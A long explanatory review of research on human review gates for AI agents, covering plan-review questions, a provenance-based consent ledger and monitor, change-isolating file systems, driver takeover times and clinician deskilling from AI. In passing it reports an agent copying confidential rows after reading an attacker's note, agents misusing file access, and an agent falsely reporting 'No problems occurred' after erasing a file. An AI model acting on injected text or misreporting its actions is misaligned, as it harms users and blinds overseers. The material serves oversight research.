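The next step differed between groups. People in the assumptions group opened at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed there, by choosing from a short list or writing their own answer. People in the what-if group chose the step they thought was most critical and wrote what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the output again and wrote feedback for the AI.

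GPT-4o, now an old model, had produced the plans and drafts in advance, so everyone saw the same ones. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which the draft repeated. A review counted as correct if the feedback identified the planted error or, for plans without one, raised no false alarm.

One task asked for a report to a product team, based on more than 80 user reviews of a productivity app. Many reviewers liked the design, but others complained that notes didn't sync, recurring reminders vanished and shared files crashed the app. The plan, slightly shortened, was:

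1. Sort the reviews by common theme.
2. Find the issues and praise that come up most often.
3. Group the feedback into broader categories, such as design and performance.
4. Choose quotes to support each insight.
5. Emphasise the positives and prioritise general usability improvements.
6. Combine the insights into one narrative.

Step 5 is the planted error. The resulting draft describes a largely positive experience and dismisses the complaints as minor friction in a few reviews.

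Someone in the assumptions group who opened step 5 saw two possible assumptions. One was "Highlighting positives maintains team confidence and that is most important", and the other was that a balanced view is more persuasive. The what-if group saw the list of six steps and the question "What happens if this step fails or changes?" No answer in either group counted as wrong, and a person could pass the assumptions gate by opening only step 1.

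The first of those assumptions nearly states the fault. In another task, the user wanted a summary of council minutes that included action items, but the plan left them out. One of the assumptions offered for that task was "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness." The what-if question was a fixed template and gave no such clues. The assumptions questions may therefore have worked partly by pointing to the error, which will be harder to do when nobody knows where the error is.

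### What the questions changed

The table gives the order of the groups and the differences that remained statistically significant after Ghosh and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The effect sizes V and r range from 0 (no difference) to 1, so all of these differences are small.

| Measure | Order of the groups | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reviews | Assumptions highest, then both, no questions, what-if | Assumptions above what-if (V = 0.12) |
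| Overreliance (missed a planted error) | Assumptions lowest, what-if highest | Assumptions below what-if (V = 0.19) |
| Underreliance (rejected sound work) | Assumptions lowest, then both, what-if, no questions | None |
| Changed their readiness rating | Assumptions most often, then both, what-if, no questions | Assumptions above no questions and above what-if (V = 0.12 each) |
| Workload of the whole task | No clear order | None |
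| Mental demand of the questions | Assumptions lowest | Assumptions below both (r = 0.12) |
| Helpfulness of the questions | Both highest | Both above assumptions (r = 0.17) and above what-if (r = 0.10) |

For groups of this size, a V of 0.19 means a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. The assumptions group had the lowest overreliance and underreliance, as we would expect if the questions helped people tell good plans from bad ones instead of making them suspicious of every plan. But the difference in underreliance could easily be due to chance.

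The experiment doesn't settle whether the assumptions questions work better than no questions, which is what designers mainly want to know. The differences between the assumptions group and the group with no questions in correct reviews, overreliance and underreliance could all be due to chance. In an appendix analysis that adjusts for the task and for people's traits, the assumptions group ranks last, with 33% of reviews correct, compared with 52% for people with no questions.

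That appendix probably counts mistakes instead of correct answers. Contrary to the main results, it ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order and shows people doing better on the faulty plans than on the sound ones. Corrected for this, the figures would be 67% with the assumptions questions and 48% with no questions. They would still be weak evidence, because the appendix gives two very different p-values (0.002 and 0.33) for the same comparison.

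Asking both kinds of questions together did no better than asking the assumptions questions alone, although people found the combination the most helpful. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that combining questions may divide people's attention too much. They also write that people found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumptions questions, but the experiment's ratings show no reliable difference between the two. In the interviews, where everyone tried each kind separately, six of the 12 participants liked the assumptions questions best and four preferred the what-if questions.

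In the interviews, five people had started with the draft, and three used the plan only for occasional reference. Both the assumptions and what-if questions led people to check steps they had skipped and return to the source material. One participant had skimmed the report on the app without knowing how to begin checking it. The assumptions question led them back to a particular step, where they noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information the task didn't supply. The what-if questions took more effort, and people often used them to double-check the plan's logic instead of imagining a different outcome.

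The experiment could have understated the benefit of the questions. Even people who only clicked "Proceed" had to write feedback afterwards and could earn a bonus if the feedback was good. A real user who can accept a plan with one click would probably check less than they did.

Other features of the study could have exaggerated the benefit. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to groups in rotation, yet only 45 finished in the assumptions group, compared with 60 in the group with no questions, a difference they attribute to people dropping out. If the less patient people left, the rest might have done well without any questions. The statistical tests also appear to treat answers from the same person as independent evidence, which makes differences look more certain than they are. When Ghosh and colleagues accounted for repeated answers and personal traits, the groups no longer differed reliably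 in how often people changed their ratings.

The participants were professional or semi-professional knowledge workers, but the tasks were invented, so they had no intentions of their own to compare with the plan. Ghosh and colleagues caution against generalising the results to programming or data analysis, where they think what-if questions might be more useful for finding edge cases.

### What makes a question worth asking

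Neither kind of question had a right answer, so the gate couldn't distinguish a considered response from a random click. A better question has an answer in the material that somebody can check. The reviewer should have to read the material to answer it, and the answer should be relevant to whether to approve the plan.

Suppose the agent in the invoice example presents this plan, after the user has asked it to send the auditor only the summary totals:

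1. Open this month's supplier invoices.
2. Match each invoice to a payment.
3. Save the matched rows in report.csv.
4. Email report.csv to the auditor.

| Question | Correct answer | Must she read to answer it? | Could the answer change her decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you sure you want to run this plan? | None in the material | No | No |
| Which file will the auditor receive? | report.csv | Yes, step 4 | No |
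| What will that file contain? | A row for every matched invoice | Yes, step 3 | Yes |
| What does the plan assume the auditor may see? | Individual invoices | Yes, the plan and the user's request | Yes |

The second and third questions both test comprehension, but only the third is about the fault. Software could mark the answer to the third, for instance by offering "totals" and "individual invoices" as choices. But a reviewer can answer correctly and approve anyway, just as some people typed "Miicr0s0ft" and then installed the program. The assumptions question makes her compare the plan with what the user allowed, but a correct answer can take many forms, so a person or another model has to mark it. A gate could ask what the file will contain, which software can mark, and then show her answer beside the user's original request, which might prompt her to compare them. No study covered here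 has tested this combination.

Answering the questions should also take much less work than doing the task. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. A reviewer asked what report.csv will contain can find the answer in one line of the plan. If she had to match the invoices herself, she would probably guess.

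Questions about a plan can't catch errors that arise when the agent carries it out. In the original invoice scenario, the agent copied the raw rows only after reading an attacker's note, so the plan could have looked perfect. The council task has a smaller, apparently accidental example. The draft says that the motion passed unanimously, but the minutes say only that it carried. A reviewer could answer every question about the plan and miss this, but she would look at the right line if asked, "What do the minutes say about the vote?"

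### Explaining code before accepting it

Programmers can easily avoid reading AI-written code by running it instead. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), software engineers used a coding agent called Cline, and their engagement declined as the task went on. Once the agent had produced the correct Excel file, they made no further changes to the code. Checking the file took far less effort than reviewing the program that produced it.

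A correct result can be mistaken for understanding. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found that programmers using GitHub Copilot could score well on tests while understanding little of the code. Those who understood more kept switching between writing code and inspecting it. This doesn't prove that inspection caused the understanding, since stronger programmers may inspect more.

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested a gate that required novices to explain AI-generated code before they could use it. In the experiment, 78 novices had 90 minutes to build a course-scheduling web application. A third worked by hand, a third used an AI model freely, and a third used the same model behind the gate. Whenever the model generated a block of code, novices in the gated group had to explain its logic and how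 it handled "state updates", meaning changes to the data the application keeps track of. A second model scored each explanation from 1 to 5. If the score was below 3, the code stayed locked and the novice received hints in the form of further questions.

Then everyone lost access to the AI, and Sankaranarayanan put a bug into each person's application. When a student enrolled in a course, it appeared on the screen but vanished when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the bug.

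| | By hand | AI, no gate | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features working, on average | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Time spent building | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| Failed to fix the bug, of 26 | 8 | 20 | 10 |

The gate halved the number of failures, though with such small groups the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 63 percentage points. Building took 16 minutes longer, an increase of about a third. Novices reached the gate between six and seven times each and needed 2.4 attempts on average to pass. In 62% of the rejected attempts, they had only repeated the prompt or the names in the code, which a free-text box that didn't check answers would have accepted.

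The choice of question probably explains much of the effect. The gate's questions repeatedly covered state updates, and the bug was in a state update. One of the passing answers used to calibrate the judge explained the keyword that the bug removed. The experiment shows that people who have to explain a particular part of the code are better at repairing that part, but not that they would find a bug somewhere else. It also doesn't measure whether the gate makes people reject bad code, because the bug came after the gate.

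At first, 72% of the novices who used the gate called it annoying or an obstacle. Among those who fixed the bug, 64% said they knew where to look only because of the gate. Professionals might be less forgiving, especially if they already understood the code. They could also bypass the gate by pasting the question into a chatbot and submitting its explanation.

Multiple-choice questions don't need a model to mark the answers. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) used four for each piece of code, about its purpose, its structure, how to maintain it and what it would do when run. Participants had only two to three minutes, so they couldn't put off reading until the questions appeared. The study used the questions to measure understanding, but the one about what the code does when run would suit a review gate well, because it has a definite answer that software can get by running the code,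 ideally in a sandbox.

A gate can also put questions to the reviewer before showing the code. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kazemitabaar and others that compared ways of keeping novice programmers engaged. The most effective, "Lead and Reveal", took them through the intermediate steps of a solution before revealing it. Like pre-commitment, this has the drawback that the person has to do some of the work the AI was supposed to save.

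### Prompts that require no answer

A gentler option is to show a criticism beside the AI's suggestion and let the reviewer decide what to do with it. Drosos and Toronto (2025), in *It makes you think*, tested these "provocations" on 24 people who were using AI to draw up shortlists. Each was a short note on the risks, limits or biases of a factor the AI had suggested. The notes could prompt critical thinking, but how people experienced them depended on the task's urgency and importance, their own expertise and responsibility, and whether they could act on the criticism. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) argues for tailoring these prompts to a field, as in ArtBot, a program that guides people through an analysis with layered questions.

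Provocations take little time, but reviewers can skip them, and after a few weeks may start ignoring them as they do other repeated warnings. Reports of deeper thinking are also weak evidence of better decisions. People in the plan-review experiment rated the two questions together as most helpful, but did not review more accurately with them.

Withholding part of the AI's answer forces the reviewer to be more involved but gives her less to check. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people relied on wrong answers less when shown partial solutions than when shown no explanation, and least when shown complete solutions. If an agent hid step 3 of the invoice plan to make the reviewer think, she couldn't check the step she most needs to see.

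### When the same model writes the questions

Writing good questions by hand for every plan would take too long, so a model will usually have to write them. But a model that misses a problem when planning may miss it again when writing the questions. The reviewer would then answer sensible questions that don't address the problem, and approve the plan with more confidence than before.

The plan-review experiment can't resolve this objection. GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the assumptions questions, but it had been told to plant the errors, so it wasn't blind to that kind of error. The questions also had faults. One assumption offered in the app-review task referred to a 300-word limit, although the task set no limit and the draft was 521 words long.

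Having a different company's model check the plan helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more when they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Sankaranarayanan chose a judge from a different company because models tend to favour output in their own style. But models from different companies still share some mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of AI judge. The second model is therefore a weaker safeguard than you might expect from its separate origin. Similarly, Anthropic's testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier.

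The information given to the question-writing model may matter as much as who made the model. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), language models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without dependable outside feedback, and a model that checks another's work may receive the user's prompt but not the policy that applies. A model given only the invoice plan isn't told that the individual rows should stay in-house, and it can't easily write questions about a step the plan omits.

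Both problems are smaller if the questions come from the user's request instead of the plan. Before the agent starts planning, software could turn each of the user's conditions into a question, such as "Which step reduces the invoices to totals?" The reviewer would look for an answer in the four steps and find none. A model could still misread the request, but the user could check a short list of conditions once, before seeing a plan that might sway her.

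## Showing where a proposed action came from

Approving a sound plan doesn't guarantee that each later step is safe. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the request to send report.csv breaks the user's rule only because the agent had copied raw invoice rows into the file.

### Why the last step is not enough

Suppose the agent runs this errand twice, and report.csv holds totals the first time and raw rows the second. Both times the reviewer sees the same request, to send report.csv to the auditor. If that is all she sees, she has no basis for answering differently, however carefully she reads it, so she will either approve both and let the raw rows out or reject both and block the totals the user wanted.

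Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the request to earlier events. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. In the invoice case, the reviewer could tell by opening the attachment, because raw rows look different from totals. But a list of forty customers looks the same whether the agent took it from a public website or a confidential contract.

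Prompts that hide what an action does have contributed to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative (a few reports had both problems). One prompt asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. An ordinary build command can likewise run a malicious component that reads the user's login keys.

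These counts show that inattention isn't the only reason reviews fail. They don't measure how often prompts mislead, because people are more likely to post about disasters than about uneventful weeks, and 83 of the 290 reports describe weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

### The ledger and the record behind it

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it. Below that, it lists the pending action's exact tool, file and recipient beside the file's history. A single statement of the combined consequence appears directly above the approve and deny buttons. For the invoices, the statement begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that approving would transfer the file to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events that support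 the statement.

The reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the restriction, because the screen doesn't label the action a violation. The statement is meant to support understanding and anticipation, the two later levels in Endsley's model.

The consequence statement depends on provenance, the recorded history of where data came from and what was done to it. A recorder that the agent can't alter logs the actual details and effects of every tool call, rather than relying on the agent's own account, which can be badly wrong. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent claimed "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

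Whenever the agent writes a file, the system gives that file the ancestry of everything the agent read to make it:

$$\text{ancestry}(\text{new file}) \supseteq \text{ancestry}(\text{input}_1) \cup \dots \cup \text{ancestry}(\text{input}_k)$$

If the agent reads the invoices, writes draft.csv and copies that to report.csv, the invoices remain among the ancestors of report.csv. Renaming the file doesn't change its ancestors. The rule is deliberately cautious, since a file inherits an ancestor even if it contains none of the ancestor's text. But a good report.csv with correct totals has the same ancestors as a bad one with copied rows, because both come from the raw rows. To tell them apart, the monitor also has to check how the agent derived the file, such as whether it summed the rows or copied them.

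The monitor then returns "unknown" if the record is incomplete, "violation" if the predicted effect would break the user's restriction, and "allowed" otherwise. Without "unknown", it would have to label an action with an incomplete record as either allowed or a violation.

An approval also needs a record of what the reviewer relied on. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that GitHub's branch protection ties an approval to particular code changes but not to a frozen copy of the evidence. Someone investigating a bad change later might therefore know which code the reviewer approved but not which test results she had seen.

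### Eighty people and four screens

To test the ledger, Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four screens, 20 to each. The conventional prompt briefly described the action. The detailed prompt added the exact arguments of the tool call. The log also included the user's restriction and a full chronological history. The ledger contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence. Each volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests, for a total of 960 decisions across the study.

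| | Conventional prompt | Detailed prompt | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| d′ (from pooled decisions) | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Comprehension questions correct | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

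People with the ledger approved less than half as many harmful requests as people with the conventional prompt. They also approved fewer harmless ones, so part of the improvement came from being stricter. The rise in d′ suggests that they also got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

We can estimate how much each change contributed. Imagine people who discriminate no better than the conventional-prompt group but are strict enough to approve only 85.8% of harmless requests. With Φ converting a position on the normal curve back into a proportion, their unsafe approval rate would be

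$$\Phi\big(Z(0.858) - 1.26\big) = \Phi(-0.19) \approx 43\%$$

Strictness alone would thus have lowered unsafe approvals from 55% to about 43%, and better discrimination would account for the rest of the fall to 24%. This split is rough because the rise of about 0.5 in d′ has a margin of error of about the same size, even if we treat all the decisions as independent.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points between the conventional prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 between the log and the ledger, which organises the same facts. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and scenarios, the ledger's benefit over the log was 7.9 points. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so the ledger might help a good deal or not at all. People also decided about five seconds faster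 with the ledger than with the log, although the interval for that difference only just excludes zero.

The log added both the user's restriction and the history, so the study can't show which mattered more. A screen that added only the restriction would have been worth testing, because quoting the restriction is much easier than tracking where every file came from. The volunteers were also reviewing someone else's task, and a user who had set the restriction herself might do better with a conventional prompt than they did.

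The ledger was no better than the log for violations that depended on a connection across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence compresses these histories too much, and they propose a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation. However, *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that eight people who rated evidence for a language model's answers found long provenance hard to interpret, even when it contained nothing unnecessary.

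The volunteers were unpaid and came from social media, so they may differ from professional reviewers. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analyses and describe the results as exploratory.

Half of the requests were harmful, which probably kept people suspicious. If only 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful and the ledger group's rates stayed the same, reviewers would stop seven or eight harmful requests and about 140 good ones. Few workplaces would tolerate that for long, so reviewers would probably become more lenient and approve more unsafe requests. At the median review times, 50 requests would also take about 14 minutes longer with the ledger than with the conventional prompt.

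### What the monitor can decide alone

Every consequence statement in the experiment was correct, but a working monitor has to identify the consequences itself. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor on 120 harmful and 120 harmless actions. It flagged 107 of the harmful actions, returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. Among the harmless actions, it raised 5 false alerts and returned "unknown" for 2.

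A gate that blocked both violations and unknowns would have let through 7 harmful actions and 113 harmless ones. That gives a d′ of about 3.1, far above the 1.77 for people using the ledger, though the two tests used different cases. Anthropic's classifier also outperformed the testers at the company's permission prompts.

Hossain and colleagues also ran the monitor as an automatic gate on two small language models facing attacks. The gate reduced the number of runs in which the models carried out harmful actions from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks with the gate on.

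If software can already identify a violation, asking a person to find it again adds little. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the gate decide the cases it can and sending people the rest, with the missing evidence stated explicitly. They did not test how well people judge those cases, which are presumably the hardest.

The monitor also depends on a complete record. When part of the record was missing, it detected only 64% of cumulative violations. Blocking the unknowns reduced the completion rate for harmless errands to 77%. Real agents use many tools that other companies run, so gaps in the record are likely.

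### False confidence

A display can help people work faster without helping them find more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The agent's trace records its steps, with explanations and screenshots.

In the first study, one task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the users noticed.

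The second study compared summaries of finished tasks. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two designs were tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. An agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still copy the wrong price, which a flowchart of its steps wouldn't show.

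For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace, highlighted the relevant passages and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

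With the new display, people made 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. The reported averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer good answers. The new display therefore didn't help people catch more errors, and they were more confident about the ones they missed. With so few judgements, chance could explain the time saving, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero.

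The checklist may have caused some of this confidence. It was based on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick beside that requirement. The ledger avoids both problems because its facts come from an independent recorder and it gives no verdict.

Confidence also matched accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. Hossain and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong. Lower is better, and always answering "50%" would score 0.25. The score was 0.143 with the ledger and 0.164 with the log.

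These results are consistent because the ledger's statements were always true, while some of the ticks were false. If the monitor failed to connect report.csv with the raw rows, its statement might be as reassuring as a green tick. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call for a study that shows people deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries. Until someone runs one, the evidence supports the ledger only when its record is correct.

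People can also be overconfident without a misleading display. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. When the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, people often missed it but remained highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. People readily identified defects that made the automatic checks fail visibly. This suggests a gate should try to make hidden problems visible rather than describe the agent's work at greater length.

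### Reviewing effects that have already happened

A gate can sometimes let an agent act provisionally and show the user the action's actual effects instead of a prediction. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. The user reviews a list of the files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted. After a harmless-looking script runs, the list might show that it added a stranger's key to the file that controls who can log in to the user's computer.

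The agent can also inspect the changes and undo its own mistakes. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. With YoloFS, agents completed 99% of 112 routine tasks, the same rate as without it, and interrupted the user less often. The results don't show how often a person reading the list would spot a harmful change.

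This approach can't recall an email or make an agent forget a password it has read, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. A list of changes also doesn't show where a new file's contents came from. In the invoice example, the list would show that the agent had created report.csv, but the reviewer would still have to work out that its rows came from data the user wanted to keep in-house.

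### Catching up in the middle of other work

The volunteers in the ledger study were only reviewing, but a user may be writing a report when the prompt appears and may have forgotten what the agent was doing. The closest measurements of how long people take to catch up come from partly automated cars, which sometimes prompt an inattentive driver to take back control.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, measured from such a request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Claims Journal (2017) reports that Eriksson and Stanton found a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. A system designed for the average driver would therefore give slower drivers too little time.

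Understanding the situation takes longer. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct where the cars were. Their accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving at about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgements of the cars' relative speeds, which a driver needs to anticipate what will happen, were still improving at 20 seconds.

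*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds in a driving simulator. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as when driving themselves. Tan and Zhang (2022), in *The effects of takeover request lead time on drivers' situation awareness*, found that for a planned motorway exit, awareness levelled off with 16 to 30 seconds of warning. Some drivers took over before they had enough awareness, even though they could have waited.

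The general pattern probably applies to review gates, because a reviewer can click "approve" well before she understands the request. The number of seconds is unlikely to be the same, because a driver who looks up can see most of what matters through the windscreen, while a reviewer needs to know about events that are already over. In the ledger study, people typically spent more than half a minute on each request, even with the relevant history on the screen. People checking Magentic-UI's finished work took nearly four minutes per answer.

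An agent can also wait for an answer, whereas a car keeps moving towards the exit. This gives the reviewer time to catch up, but it also lets her put the review off. Tan and Zhang's drivers, who were playing a phone game, waited longer to take over the more warning they had, up to the longest warning of 60 seconds. A reviewer who leaves a prompt until the evening may remember even less about the task. One Magentic-UI user told Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues that it was hard to go back to a task after failing to check it immediately.

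## Regular periods of work without the aid

A reviewer can use a file's history or question a plan only if she is paying attention and still knows the work. One way to maintain both is to have her regularly make decisions on the underlying task without the machine's help. A radiologist, for example, might read every tenth scan with the software switched off. She never sees the machine's answer for those scans, whereas a reviewer who decides first on each case sees it a moment later.

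Unaided work could restore a reviewer's attention during a shift, preserve her skill over months or years, and show how well she does alone, so that her employer can compare this with her aided work. The evidence for these benefits is uneven, and a schedule designed for one may work poorly for another.

### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested how a period of manual work affects attention. In three 30-minute flight simulation sessions, people tracked a target and managed fuel while monitoring an automated engine-status task for failures. In the middle of the second session, one group did the engine task by hand for 10 minutes, then returned it to the automation. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took over the task. The control groups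 left it automated throughout.

All participants detected few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Both groups given a manual period detected significantly more failures afterward. Only 40 minutes of monitoring followed that period, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain would last through a working day.

It also doesn't show why the manual period helped. Handling the engine task may have reminded people what a fault looks like, or any change of activity may have made them more alert. A comparison group that spent the 10 minutes on something unrelated would have helped separate these explanations.

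Giving manual work only to people who need it would save time, but at a live gate a manager would need planted errors or a review of past decisions to tell who was missing failures.

Engineers call this kind of shifting between person and machine adaptive automation. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes its aim as keeping a person's workload within a proper range, because too little work can be as harmful as too much. The paper cites seven studies, including the 1996 experiment, as evidence of benefits such as better situation awareness and preserved skills. But a 90-minute experiment can't show whether people keep a skill for months.

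### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the usual measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the screen. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

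The researchers compared unaided examinations from about three months before the AI's introduction with those from AI-free days in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

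The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). They are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest change.

After the centres in this study introduced AI, they still did almost half of their examinations (648 of 1,382) without it, and unaided detection fell anyway. The fall might have been larger without those unaided days, but no centre used the AI every day, so there is nothing to compare with. Commentators often cite the study as a reason to schedule unaided work, but it shows only a possible loss of skill and doesn't establish that rotation prevents one.

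### What else could have caused the drop

As with the antibiotic prompt, a before-and-after comparison includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload may have left doctors more tired or given them less time.

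The two totals leave out the screening examinations that the centres had stopped doing, so the doctors' overall workload may have risen much less than the totals did. The change in patients is harder to rule out as an explanation. The drop persisted after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60. But they didn't know the reason for 37% of the examinations, and people from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas.

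Chance may also have exaggerated the drop. Detection fell at all four centres, but it fell most at the two that had started with the highest rates, including one that dropped 12 percentage points from 39.7%. Unusually high rates tend to be followed by rates closer to the average, even when nothing else changes.

On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This was also lower than the 28.4% before AI was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. Detection would fall on days with and without AI if the patients had changed, or if doctors had started searching less carefully all the time and the AI made up for part of the loss.

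Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on the AI made doctors less motivated and focused when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the AI was on. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits. The right schedule for unaided work depends on which explanation is correct, because old habits may return within days of switching the software off, while a lost skill has to be relearned.

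### Later studies found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The study measured the share of examinations with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

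| Detection rate | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed reliably between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the plausible change ranges from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so the study does not rule out a moderate loss. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss, because their last phase came an average of about 17 months after their first.

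Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, a few weeks without AI might restore careful searching better than alternate days without it, because one day is too short for the habit of relying on AI to wear off. Nobody has compared the two schedules.

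Results from a Japanese hospital count against that idea. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years in which half of the hospital's examination rooms had AI. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, finds the results reassuring but notes that they come from only one centre and that developers of the AI system took part in the research.

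These results could mean that rotation works, that it is unnecessary, or that there is a loss of skill too small for any of the studies to detect. To find out, researchers could randomly assign some doctors to use AI on every case and others to work unaided on one case in ten, then test everyone without AI a year later.

### Whether the lost skill matters

New tools often make old skills obsolete without harm. In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Robert Wachter, chair of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, gives the example of the stethoscope. Many doctors would struggle to examine a heart without one, as their eighteenth-century predecessors had to, but few patients are worse off for that.

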